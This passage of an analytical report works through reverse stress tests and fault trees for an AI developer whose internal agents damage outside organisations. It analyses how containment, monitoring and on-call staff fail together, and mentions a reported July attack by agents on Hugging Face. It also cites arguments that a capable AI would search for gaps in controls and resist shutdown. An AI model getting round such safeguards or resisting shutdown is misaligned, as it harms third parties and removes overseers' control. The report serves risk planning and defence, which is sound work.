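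A useful plan would name the staff who must stay, restrict who may buy the model weights and set aside money to protect the weights. If security and monitoring cost $30m a month and a sale takes six months, the company needs $180m that its other creditors cannot claim. It must reserve that money while it is still financially healthy, as Switzerland now wants its largest banks to do with collateral.

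Regulators require living wills from banks because one bank's collapse can bring down others. The case for requiring them from AI developers is weaker, because most customers of a failed developer could switch to a rival and the rule would cost small developers proportionally more than large ones. These are good reasons to limit the plan to custody of the weights and essential services, but weaker reasons to have no plan, since a thief needs to steal the weights only once. A living will would not have helped with the July attack, which happened at a company with plenty of money.

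### AI scenarios in bank stress tests

There are also calls to add AI to banks' existing stress tests. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to run AI-specific stress tests of the financial system. The FCA had said in 2025 that it planned no extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones.

Stress tests based on a general recession can miss the risk from loans concentrated in one industry. Supervisors could reasonably object that an AI shock would reach banks through things they already test, and the 58% fall in share prices in the American scenario for 2026 is severe enough for a collapse in the value of AI companies. Suppose, though, that $15bn of the typical bank's $150bn of company loans went to builders of data centres. At the 6% loss rate in the ordinary scenario, the bank would lose $0.9bn on them.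 If demand for AI computing collapsed and it lost 40%, the loss would be $6bn. The extra $5.1bn would lower its CET1 ratio by about one percentage point.

A failure of the AI systems that banks themselves use is harder to test. As with insurers' customers, supervisors would first need to know which banks rely on the same model, for example to detect fraud or approve loans. Otherwise each bank would invent its own error, and the results could not be meaningfully combined. Even with that information, the tests would measure only the banks' losses.

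## A worked reverse stress test for an AI developer

This section works through a reverse stress test for an invented AI developer. All numbers are illustrative. The developer has $8bn in cash and runs several hundred AI agents on its own computers to write and test software. These agents carry out long tasks without a person approving each step.

### The endpoint

The exercise assumes that agents the developer runs internally have caused $1bn of damage to outside organisations, and that the developer is still solvent. Even if courts made it pay for all of the damage, it would have $7bn left.

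Staff should settle the wording of the outcome before going further. The *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), written for NASA, tells analysts to state precisely what has gone wrong and under what conditions. "Our AI harms third parties" could mean anything from a crashed website to a regional blackout. In this example, the $1bn covers repairs, stolen money and lost business at every organisation the agents harmed, and all harm with a single cause counts as one event.

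### Working back one step at a time

A fault tree is a diagram with an undesired event at the top and its causes underneath. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own. Fault trees originated in American missile and space programmes in the 1960s. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) wrote the original *Fault Tree Handbook* for the nuclear industry.

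In this case four things must all have happened, so an AND gate joins them. For each one, staff ask what would have to be true and what evidence would show it.

| Link | What would have to be true | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Agents attempted a harmful action | Harming an outside system helped them finish a task, or somebody gave them a bad instruction | Records of agents going beyond their tasks, including attempts that safeguards blocked |
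| Containment did not hold | The agents had some route to outside systems | A full list of outside connections, who approved each one and when somebody last checked it |
| Monitoring did not catch it | Nobody recorded the activity, or the monitoring system rated it as normal | The share of agents' activity on record, and how often monitoring catches harmless planted incidents |
| People did not stop it in time | Nobody was on duty, or the person on duty was unsure of their authority | Staff rotas, written authority to stop agents, and timings from drills |

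Stamatelatos and colleagues advise analysts to look for the immediate cause of each event. If the developer's staff go straight from "agents damaged outside companies" to "the agents escaped", they miss the possibility that the agents didn't need to escape because somebody had given them access to a customer's system. In a similar example from their handbook, an analyst who blames a missing electrical output on a missing input overlooks the possibility that the device itself is broken.

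Under the handbook's "No Miracles" rule, analysts may not use a lucky accident to stop the harm. For example, if the agents' access to an outside system would normally last all weekend, the analyst can't have it expire on Saturday. If a safeguard would normally block an action, the analyst must explain specifically what defeated it, not just write that the AI got round the monitoring.

The staff can stop at a cause that somebody could measure or change, such as "nobody recorded what this project's agents were doing". Stamatelatos and colleagues have seen more trees that go too deep than trees that stop too early. A valve, for example, can have over a hundred parts, most of which have little or no failure data. They also warn that a tree contains only the causes its analysts consider realistic. The developer should therefore invite people from outside the team, such as a customer's security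 staff, who will consider different causes realistic.

### Whether there are really three safeguards

Suppose containment, monitoring and the people on duty each fail in 1 of every 10 harmful attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail in 1 of every 1,000. With five such attempts a year, the disaster would happen about once every 200 years.

This calculation assumes that each safeguard can stop the harm alone, but drawing the tree may show that some can't. Suppose the monitoring system only sends an alert, and the people on duty have to read it and stop the agents. Monitoring and people then form one safeguard that fails if either part fails, which happens 19% of the time. Containment and this combined safeguard both fail in 1 of every 53 attempts, so the disaster is almost 20 times as likely as the developer thought.

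The safeguards count as three only if monitoring stops the agents automatically and people have another way to find out, such as a phone line that victims can call. The rest of the example assumes that the developer has arranged both.

### Finding the shared cause

The staff now have to explain how all three safeguards failed on the same weekend. Three unrelated failures are possible but far-fetched, so they look for a simpler explanation. When they compare their answers for the three safeguards, they notice that each depends on a label that an engineer gives every new project. Wrongly labelling a project "routine test" would weaken all three, because containment then allows more outside connections, monitoring checks only a sample of the activity, and nobody is on call at weekends.

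Suppose a wrong label disables all three safeguards in 1 of every 50 attempts. In the other 49, the safeguards still fail together 1 time in 1,000 for separate reasons. The chance that all three fail on any attempt is 1/50 + 49/50 × 1/1,000, or about 1 in 48. With five attempts a year, the disaster now happens about once in ten years.

If all three safeguards have failed, there is a 95% chance that a wrong label is the reason (2% divided by 2.098%). Wrong labels are rare overall but present in nearly all the disasters, so people who start from a disaster are much more likely to find them. In a forward test, each team would probably try its own safeguard on a correctly labelled project and honestly report that it fails 1 time in 10.

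The shared cause also changes which improvements are worth making.

| Change | Chance that every safeguard fails |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 48 |
| Each safeguard's separate failures become half as common | 1 in 50 |
| Add a fourth safeguard that relies on the same label | 1 in 50 |
| Halve the number of wrong labels | 1 in 91 |
| Make containment ignore the label | 1 in 340 |

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In the NASA handbook's example, three components that each fail 1 time in 1,000 would all fail together 1 time in a billion if their failures were independent. If 1% of failures have a cause that affects all three, they fail together 1 time in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as often.

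The handbook's 1% is a share of each component's failures, which engineers estimate from records. The equivalent share for the developer is about a sixth, because each safeguard fails in 11.8% of attempts and the label accounts for 2 of those percentage points. The developer could check this figure by asking, whenever one safeguard fails, whether the others would have held.

The estimate could easily be wrong. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, has found that shared causes often account for much of the risk from a fault at a plant, but its staff also warn that uncertain modelling can overstate them. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) assesses a newer approach that builds the specific causes of failure into the estimate. The developer's conclusion would hold even if the estimate were far too high. If a wrong label disabled the safeguards in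 only 1 of every 1,000 attempts, the chance of all three failing would still be 1 in 500, double the figure that assumes independence.

### Two industrial accidents with shared causes

In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged cables for duplicate sets of equipment needed to shut the reactors down safely. According to the NRC, the duplicates were not independent because their cables were too close together. The NRC later required plants to separate them, for example with a barrier that could withstand fire for three hours.

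The cause can also lie in how people work. In December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England and exploded. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, reports that staff had apparently not set up a monitoring function on the tank's gauge correctly. A separate switch, meant to act if the fuel rose too high, also failed. The JRC's list of underlying causes includes tired operating staff, a maintenance company that did not understand the switch, and inspectors who missed how poorly the site controlled its operations.

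*A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven studies of the safeguards against overfilling at British fuel sites. Even after Buncefield, some analysts had broken the start of an accident into several errors, given each a probability and treated them as independent without good reason, which could have made accidents look unrealistically rare. Human error dominated many of the estimates. Only one study tested how its result changed with its assumptions, and it varied only one assumption. The reviewers worked only from the companies' documents, so some of their criticisms may be unfair.

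The British workplace safety regulator adds that independence is hard to demonstrate when the same operator runs a process and acts as a safeguard (HSE, 2016). The AI developer would have this problem if the engineer who labels a project also received its alerts.

### Fifty hours

If the agents do $20m of damage an hour, the total reaches $1bn after 50 hours. Detection, decision and shutdown together must therefore take less than 50 hours, and whatever time remains is the margin. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* divides the time in much the same way for nuclear operators, into the delay before a warning appears, the time to diagnose the problem and choose a response, and the time to carry it out.

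The developer's written plan has an estimate for each stage. The developer checks these estimates with an unannounced drill that starts on a Friday night.

| | Written plan | Friday night drill |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 hours | 14 hours |
| Decision | 1 hour | 11 hours |
| Shutdown | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Total | 4 hours | 31 hours |
| Damage by then | $80m | $620m |
| Margin | 46 hours | 19 hours |

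In the drill, nobody read the alert until Saturday. The engineer who read it was unsure whether she could interrupt other teams' work and spent most of the day trying to reach a director. The shutdown then took six hours because nobody had a complete list of the computers the agents were using. Since shutdown takes six hours, the order has to come by hour 44. An NRC study similarly calculated the latest time at which reactor operators could act and still meet the safety criteria.

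The developer should not treat all 19 hours as spare. The NRC wants extra time in plans for reactor fires because a drill can't reproduce everything. Operators may find a locked door or a stiff valve, smoke may slow them down, and some crews are faster than others. In drills, they can often only pretend to turn a valve because the plant is running. The developer's staff may also only pretend to shut down the agents, to avoid disrupting real work. If the real response took a little over 60% longer than the drill, the damage would pass $1bn.

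The NRC also asks whether the fire could damage the equipment needed to respond to it, including instruments and communications. The developer has to ask whether its agents could reach the staff's chat system, their accounts or the shutdown control. If they could, the drill should make staff respond without these tools.

The most doubtful assumption is that the damage continues at a steady $20m an hour. If the rate instead doubles every ten hours from that starting point, the damage reaches $1bn in less than 22 hours. The response in the drill would then have ended nine hours too late, after about $2.2bn of damage. But the developer could gain time by catching the agents before they do any harm, as OpenAI's replay of the July attack suggests its new monitoring would have done.

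If damage could reach $1bn within minutes, people can't be the safeguard. Companies can easily drift into relying on them anyway, as happened at some American nuclear plants. In the 1990s it emerged that a fire barrier material used at many plants would not withstand fire for as long as it was supposed to. Some plants did not replace it and instead planned for staff to operate equipment by hand during a fire, without the NRC's approval. The NRC would accept such plans if a plant could show that they would work. An AI developer that relies on the engineer on call to cover every weakness in its containment should also have to show that its plan would work.

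### Signs, triggers and people

The staff can now turn the causes they found into warning signs, and give each one a trigger and a person who must act.

| Early sign | Trigger | Who decides | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment blocks agents from systems outside their task | Five blocked attempts by one project in a day | Safety engineer on duty | Pause the project within the hour |
| Agents work without a record of what they do | A gap of 15 minutes | Head of monitoring, or the deputy on duty | Pause those agents until recording resumes |
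| An outside organisation reports suspicious activity | One credible report | Security officer on duty | Stop all agents with outside access, then investigate |
| An engineer gives a project a lower-risk label | Any such change | A reviewer from another team | Keep the old label until the reviewer agrees |

Blocked attempts are the most useful of these signs because they appear while the safeguards still work. The developer should name a person and a deputy for each role on every shift, since participants in the drill spent most of a day looking for someone with authority.

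The security officer needs permission to stop the agents on a report that may turn out to be false. Suppose stopping the agents costs the developer $2m an hour in lost work and an investigation takes five hours, so stopping them first costs $10m. Suppose also that, if the report is true, leaving them running during the investigation costs outsiders $100m. Stopping first is then right whenever the chance that the report is true is above 1 in 10.

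But if the developer expects to pay only 5% of outsiders' losses, waiting costs it at most $5m. Counting only its own losses, it should let the agents run even if it is almost sure the report is true. The directors should therefore base the trigger on outsiders' losses, write it down before any incident, and promise not to punish an officer who acts on a false alarm.

Some changes should not wait for a trigger. The developer can apply containment regardless of the label, put somebody on duty at weekends and keep a full list of the computers its agents use. Suppose the containment change costs $15m a year because engineers lose convenient access to outside systems. If there are five attempts a year, the change lowers the yearly chance of the disaster from about 10% to 1.5%, which reduces outsiders' expected losses by $90m a year. If there is only one attempt a year, the reduction is $18m,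 slightly more than the change costs.

### The same case in a risk register

The developer's risk register, a list of risks that each have a score and an owner, might already contain every part of this disaster.

| Entry | Owner | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents gain access beyond their test environment | Infrastructure team | Unlikely (2) | Moderate (3) | 6 |
| Monitoring misses agents' activity | Monitoring team | Unlikely (2) | Minor (2) | 4 |
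| Slow response to an incident at night or weekends | Operations team | Unlikely (2) | Moderate (3) | 6 |

Each entry is reasonable on its own, but each owner rates the impact assuming the other safeguards will work, so nobody records a catastrophe. Nobody lists a wrong label either, because no team is responsible for labels. If somebody added "all safeguards fail together", they would probably multiply the three chances, call the result "rare" and score it 1 × 5 = 5, lower than the scores for two of its parts.

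Combining the entries afterwards would not solve this. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn against building a fault tree from lists that start with individual failures and record their effects, because people can compile such a list without working out how the failures relate to one another. They do recommend using the lists to check a finished tree. If a register entry is missing from the developer's tree, the staff should find out why.

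### How the exercise goes wrong

| Fault | Sign |
|---|---|
| The endpoint is convenient | The existing plan keeps the damage below it, and the exercise recommends nothing |
| The staff consider one familiar story | The scenario closely follows a recent news story, and nobody can describe another route |
| The staff assume that the safeguards are independent | They multiplied the failure rates, and nobody has listed what the safeguards have in common |
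| The AI can do anything | There is no step in the story at which a better safeguard would have helped |
| The responses are optimistic | The timings come from the written plan, and everybody answers the phone |
| Nothing changes afterwards | The actions have no owner, budget or date, and the next exercise finds the same problems |

The invented developer is close to the first of these faults. Its drill ended at 31 hours with $620m of damage, below the $1bn endpoint, so a manager could report a pass. With a $500m endpoint, the drill would have ended six hours too late. It would also have failed at $1bn if the agents had done more than about $32m of damage an hour.

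A developer running this exercise in late 2026 would probably write about agents that hack other companies, because OpenAI's agents had just done so. But agents could also cause $1bn of damage by writing faulty software that the developer approves and thousands of customers install, much as CrowdStrike's update crashed its customers' computers. Better containment of the agents would not prevent this, because the software would leave the company through an approved route.

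Managers can also respond to an unwelcome result by abandoning the method. Early in the Apollo programme, analysts calculated the chance of sending astronauts to the moon and bringing them back safely. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, the figure was so low that it discouraged NASA from further calculations of this kind until after the Challenger disaster in 1986.

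## Whether scenario methods beat likelihood scoring for rare AI catastrophes

The invented developer's risk register listed every part of its disaster but scored none of them above 6. Working backward from the disaster exposed the label that linked them. One constructed example proves little, though, and a developer wants several different things from a risk method. A developer can also use a quantitative risk model, which estimates how often each step towards a harm would happen and combines the estimates into a yearly probability or loss.

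| What the developer needs | Likelihood scoring | Forward stress test | Reverse stress test | Quantitative risk model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find causes nobody had listed | Weak | Weak, because somebody has already chosen the cause | Better, on limited evidence | Weak |
| Rank risks | Quick but unreliable for rare catastrophes | Poor | Poor | Good if the inputs are good |
| Decide how much to spend | Poor | Gives the loss but not its chance | Same, which is enough for a break-even | Good if the inputs are good |
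| Resist manipulation | Weak | Depends on who picks the scenario | Depends on who picks the endpoint | Weak unless the inputs are public |
| Let an outsider check the work | Hard | Fairly easy | Fairly easy, step by step | Possible with public inputs |

### Finding causes nobody had listed

All of these methods rely on people thinking of what could go wrong, and people rarely notice what they have left out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this in *Fault Trees* with a diagram of the reasons a car might not start, with branches such as a weak battery, a faulty fuel system and "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch, and those who saw the full diagram put about 8 under "all other problems". A second group saw a version without three branches to which the first group had assigned 39 failures, so it should have put about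 47 under "all other problems", but it put only 14 there.

Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing, increasing the last category by only about half as much as they should have. A manager who reads a risk register with a serious gap is therefore unlikely to notice anything wrong.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: people may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust that whoever drew the diagram left out only rare ones. That trust would be partly reasonable in an experiment, but it is more dangerous at a company where staff fill in an official template.

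Working backward might help people notice such gaps. The evidence comes mostly from a simpler exercise, the premortem, in which a team assumes its project has failed and lists the reasons. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had certainly happened than when they imagined it might happen.

The study by Mitchell and colleagues is often misquoted. Collins points out in *The premortem* that Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularised the method, described the result in 2007 as a 30% gain in the "ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". Mitchell and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the extra three reasons could all be wrong.

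Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) came closer to testing quality. As Collins describes it, they randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had only a contact fuse. Some teams brainstormed and others ran a premortem. A panel of senior academics scored every risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method had produced it.

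The premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored above 70 on both scales. They were also better at finding "black swans", serious problems that the planners of the real project had missed. This is the best evidence that working backward finds unforeseen causes, but the study had only 101 people in about 20 teams, and it compared premortems with brainstorming rather than scoring. Since many risk registers begin with brainstorming, the result applies to how companies list risks, not how they score them.

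People who imagine a failure may also misjudge its causes. Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 participants, who made sports predictions, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less confident, but they blamed more of the failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

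An AI developer's staff could similarly blame a brilliant attacker or a reckless rival. In the worked example, staff had to explain what had defeated each of the company's safeguards, which limited such excuses. Even so, real exercises have a modest record. At most a quarter of the euro area's banks named the closure of the Strait of Hormuz before it happened.

### A good story seems likelier than it is

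Adding detail to a story cannot make it more probable, because every added event also has to happen, but people often judge the more detailed story more likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of the same suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion.

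Many of these analysts had used scenarios in their work. The result is a serious objection to ranking risks by how convincing their scenarios are, because the risk with the best-written scenario would come first. The lower estimate, 0.14%, could still have been too low if the invasion reminded people of a route to a break in relations that the other group had not considered. A developer could run the same comparison by asking one group to judge a broad outcome and another to judge a detailed story that includes it. If the second group gives the higher probability, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

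Premortems also change people's confidence in a plan. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak under five conditions. According to Collins, imagining that the plan had failed reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or cons alone. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who reviewed a university's response to a possible security breach.

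Neither result shows that the students' new level of confidence was more accurate. If the same rebound happened at a developer, managers could finish an exercise reassured by solutions that nobody has tried. In a further experiment with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no difference in confidence between those who worked alone and those who worked in groups. A sample that small could easily miss a difference, but the result gives no reason against having staff write down their own causes before they meet.

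Likelihood scoring can rank a smaller risk above a much larger one. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that risk matrices can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when the most frequent risks are the least severe. Suppose a $50bn catastrophe has a 2% annual chance and a $100m accident has a 50% annual chance. A typical matrix that multiplies likelihood by severity might score the catastrophe 1 × 5 = 5 and the accident 4 × 3 = 12, even though the catastrophe's expected loss is $1bn a year, 20 times the accident's.

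### "Plausible" is a judgement of likelihood

Scenario methods still depend on judgments of probability, though part of their appeal is that they seem to avoid them. Somebody must decide which "severe but plausible" scenarios are likely enough to act on, and the British rule on reverse stress tests explicitly requires an assessment of likelihood.

Describing likelihood in words also hides how much people disagree. In 1951 American intelligence officials agreed on a report that warned of a "serious possibility" of a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia. When Sherman Kent, one of the officials, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. "Plausible" is just as vague, which helped managers before 2008 dismiss severe scenarios without defending a number.

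A scenario can still make the probability question easier, as it did when the typical bank considered cutting its energy loans. Suppose a safeguard costs $200m a year and would prevent 90% of a $50bn harm. If p is the yearly chance of the harm, C the cost, e the share prevented and H the size of the harm, the safeguard is worthwhile when

p × e × H > C, or p > C / (e × H)

The safeguard would prevent $45bn of harm, so its $200m cost is justified if the chance of that harm is above 0.44%, or 1 in 225. The developer's directors don't need to agree on whether the chance is 1%, 3% or 10%, because all three are above that threshold.

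| Assumption | Break-even chance in a year |
|---|---|
| $200m cost, 90% of $50bn prevented | 0.44% (1 in 225) |
| The safeguard prevents only 45% | 0.89% (1 in 113) |
| The harm is $500bn | 0.044% (1 in 2,250) |
| The developer counts only the 5% of the harm it would pay for | 8.9% (1 in 11) |

The estimate of the share prevented deserves the most suspicion. In the worked example, a fourth safeguard that relied on the same project label as the other three cut the chance of disaster by only about 4%. At that rate, the break-even chance would be about 9.5%. The directors should therefore ask what could defeat the new safeguard and the old ones together before they argue about p.

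A break-even calculation cannot rank worthwhile measures. Suppose the $50bn harm has a 0.5% chance of happening. The $200m safeguard then prevents $225m of expected harm, or about $1.10 for every dollar spent. A $20m measure that halves a $2bn harm with a 10% chance of happening prevents $100m of expected harm, or $5 for every dollar. Both measures are worth buying, but a developer with a limited budget should buy the $20m one first, and needs estimates of both probabilities to know that.

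### Risk models and expert forecasts

Researchers have tried two main ways of producing such estimates for AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks in which people use AI. Each model breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. Experts linked these quantities to AI systems' scores on hacking tests, and the researchers also used language models to simulate experts.

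A simple example shows why it helps to break expected harm into factors. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt two attacks a year, 5% of attacks succeed and each success costs the victim $3m. The expected harm is $30m a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 130, the attempts per group to three and the success rate to 8%, the expected harm rises to about $94m. It more than triples although no factor rises by more than 60%, which someone guessing the total directly could easily miss.

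But such a model covers only the attacks its designers chose to include. A model that counts only human attackers would have left out the July attack on Hugging Face.

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a leading team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Adding safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders lowered it to 0.4%.

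Nobody can check these figures against a record of such epidemics. But most of the specialists also predicted that AI would reach that level in virology after 2030, and tests suggested that a model had already done so by April 2025. That is a reason to distrust their timing, but a weaker reason to distrust their estimates of the risk once AI reaches that level.

Even a poor forecast can be good enough to base a decision on if the expected benefit far exceeds the cost. American agencies value each prevented death at about $13m, so preventing 100,000 deaths would be worth $1.3 trillion. A measure that costs $200m a year would therefore pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of such a loss by about 0.015 percentage points. The specialists expected the safeguards together to lower it by 1.1 points, about 70 times as much. One developer's $200m would buy only part of that reduction, because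 DNA suppliers and other developers would have to act too.

Forecasts are quicker than risk models and can in principle allow for causes that nobody has modelled. A risk model is more useful for choosing safeguards, because its users can see which step matters most. Comparing the estimate with the break-even threshold also suggests how precise the estimate needs to be. When the two differ by a factor of 70, refining the estimate is not worth the time.

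### Stories priced by underwriters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes separating the people who imagine catastrophes from those who judge their likelihood. An agency, which could be a public body, a non-profit or an insurer, writes a detailed story about an AI catastrophe. Underwriters, who normally price insurance, then estimate how often it would happen and how much harm it would do. The agency combines these estimates with others based on real events, publishes the story and the numbers, and starts again with a new story.

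The model comes from insurance. Expected yearly loss is λξ, where λ is the expected number of events per year and ξ is the average loss from each. The agency calculates this product separately for events that have happened and events it has imagined, then adds the two. If real AI accidents happen once every two years and cost $40m each, their expected loss is $20m a year. If the underwriters decide that an imagined $50bn catastrophe would happen once in 500 years, that adds $100m a year. An analyst who looked only at history would report $20m instead of $120m.

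The estimate still leaves out a third group, events that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst who has worked through many scenarios may become overconfident about these.

Their model does not show that the method would be more accurate. It measures the history-only analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, not against the truth, and it assumes that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero. If the underwriters estimated that the imagined catastrophe happens once in 50 years when the true rate was once in 500, they would report $1,020m instead of $120m, an error of $900m. The history-only analyst, who ignored the catastrophe, would be wrong by only $100m.

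The proposal has a partial precedent in a US federal scheme that shares terrorism losses with insurers. For 2024, the scheme's officials asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues present this as a model for AI but note that the exercise is mainly about losses. Insurers did not have to estimate the probability, which is the harder part of the proposal. In the British cyber test described earlier, insurers' estimates of likelihood varied widely.

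A very specific story is also hard to price. The chance of that bomb exploding on that corner at 11am on a stated day is practically zero, so an underwriter has to price a family of similar attacks, and somebody must decide whether that family includes other cities, materials and years. If the next story describes a similar bomb in Chicago, the agency could count much of the same risk twice.

Carpenter and colleagues expect structured stories to curb exaggerated fears as well as complacency. This could work if an underwriter sees how many steps an attacker must complete and multiplies the probabilities of those steps. But the analysts Tversky and Kahneman studied, who were also professionals, judged the longer story more likely. The agency could test for this bias by giving some underwriters the full story and others only a one-line description of the same kind of event.

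Separating the two jobs is still a good idea. A developer's safety team may want its scenario to look likely to get a budget, and the product team may want it to look unlikely, but an outside underwriter has neither motive. Underwriters would probably take more care if they had to sell cover at the price they named, but the proposal does not depend on that.

### Manipulation and outside checks

The simplest way to manipulate a likelihood score is to lower the likelihood by one band. Moving a catastrophe from "unlikely" to "rare" halves its score from 10 to 5, and an outsider can hardly prove the change wrong. Suppose the assessor says the event happens once in 100 years when it really happens once in 20. The chance of ten quiet years is 90% if the assessor is right and 60% if not, so a regulator would learn very little from a decade without a disaster.

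A quantitative model gives its owner more ways to bias the result unnoticed. If a model multiplies ten estimates and its owner lowers each one by a fifth, the result falls by almost 90%, although no single change looks outrageous. Publishing the inputs would help, but an outsider would have to dispute all ten.

How risks are grouped also affects how important they seem. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people considered a cause more important when a diagram showed it as two branches. A developer that wanted to draw attention to foreign hackers could list three kinds of them and put everything its own models might do under one heading. This would affect a reverse stress test workshop as much as a risk register.

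Scenarios have an advantage here because an outsider can check many of their steps now. If a developer claims that its staff could stop a group of agents within an hour, a regulator can demand an unannounced drill. If it claims that the agents have no route to outside systems, an auditor can look for one. These checks can show that a safeguard in the scenario does not exist, though they do not reveal the probability of the catastrophe. A regulator can further limit manipulation by setting the same endpoint for every developer and comparing the answers, as the ECB did with banks.

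### Lists that can never be complete

The most fundamental objection to scenario methods comes from Collman, Rogero and Brewer, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause disaster. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which gives their own views rather than the institute's, they argue that bridge engineers know roughly how bad a failure could be, but developers of advanced AI do not. They say developers can ask clever people to list alarming scenarios, but the list would be incomplete in ways that could prove fatal, because a system that surpasses people could do things nobody had thought of.

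They compare the problem to cybersecurity. A company that protects 99% of the ways into its network may stop fewer than 99% of attacks, because attackers look for the remaining 1%. A powerful AI system working against its developers would search for gaps in the same way. For ordinary accidents, covering 99% of the causes would remove most of the risk.

They therefore want developers to estimate the total risk, including the part from unknown causes, and to stop when it outweighs the benefits. Developers would have to estimate the chance of failing to anticipate a dangerous ability, failing to detect it and failing to control it. If each failure independently had a 10% chance, at least one would happen about 27% of the time. A developer that tested only its controls would report 10%. Collman and colleagues examined five developers' frameworks, mostly from early 2025, and found that none had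 a process for estimating the probability of these failures.

Critics are right that scenario lists are incomplete, but likelihood scoring has the same problem, since nobody can score a risk that is not in the register. Some scenario methods depend less on a list. Like the operators in Europe's nuclear tests, an AI developer can assume that its monitoring has failed without knowing what defeated it. This reply is weaker for more capable AI, because a system that can evade monitoring in unforeseen ways might also prevent staff from shutting it down. If the exercise reaches that point and nobody can name a response that would still work, the reasonable conclusion is to delay building the system, which is close to what these critics want.

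Developers can also estimate roughly how many routes to a catastrophe they have missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If two teams work separately, and one lists 20 routes and the other 15, with ten in common, then the first team has found two-thirds of the second team's routes. This suggests that its 20 routes are about two-thirds of the total, which would be 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are missing. With only three in common, the estimate would be 100, with 68 missing. Teams that share blind spots will have lists that overlap too much, so the true number missing is probably higher. The method also cannot account for routes that no person could think of.

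Collman and colleagues argue that developers should publish a number even if it is a guess, because others can then criticise it and the developer can update it. This is a good argument for openness, but a guess about unknown causes has no better foundation than a likelihood band on a risk grid. Collman and colleagues also think that commercial pressure pushes developers to play down their risks. A published figure would be most useful beside the reasoning and the break-even chance for each major decision, so that readers could see whether a higher guess would change any of those decisions.

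### The case for scoring, and the missing trial

Defenders of scoring can argue that it is quick and covers everything a company does. One person spending ten minutes on each of 200 risks would finish in about 33 hours. A reverse stress test that occupies 12 people for three weeks takes 180 person-days and covers one outcome. Nobody could do that for 200 risks, and a company that concentrated on a few spectacular scenarios might neglect fraud, fires and ordinary software faults.

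Companies can also fix some of the faults in likelihood scoring. If each band covers values ten times those of the band below, assessors can add the likelihood and severity bands instead of multiplying them, because multiplying two quantities adds their powers of ten. The $50bn catastrophe described earlier is 500 times as costly as the $100m accident, which puts it almost three bands higher on severity. It is 25 times less likely, which puts it about one and a half bands lower on likelihood, so it would correctly rank first. Adding bands corrects the arithmetic, but the likelihood of a rare catastrophe is still unknown.

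Scoring therefore makes sense for sorting everyday risks, provided that a low likelihood score cannot remove a catastrophe from the list. A developer could reverse stress test every risk in the top impact band, whatever its likelihood. Scoring covers only the risks somebody has listed, which weakens the claim that it covers everything.

Nobody appears to have run a direct trial of these methods on AI risk. The existing experiments used students, engineers and online volunteers, and the banks' record concerns a different kind of loss. A trial would not be hard to design. Researchers could give teams the facts known before an unpublished near miss at a developer, then have some teams score risks and others work back from the outcome. Judges who did not know which method each team had used would count how many teams found the real cause. The well-known incidents of 2026 would be less suitable,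 because most people in the field already know what happened.

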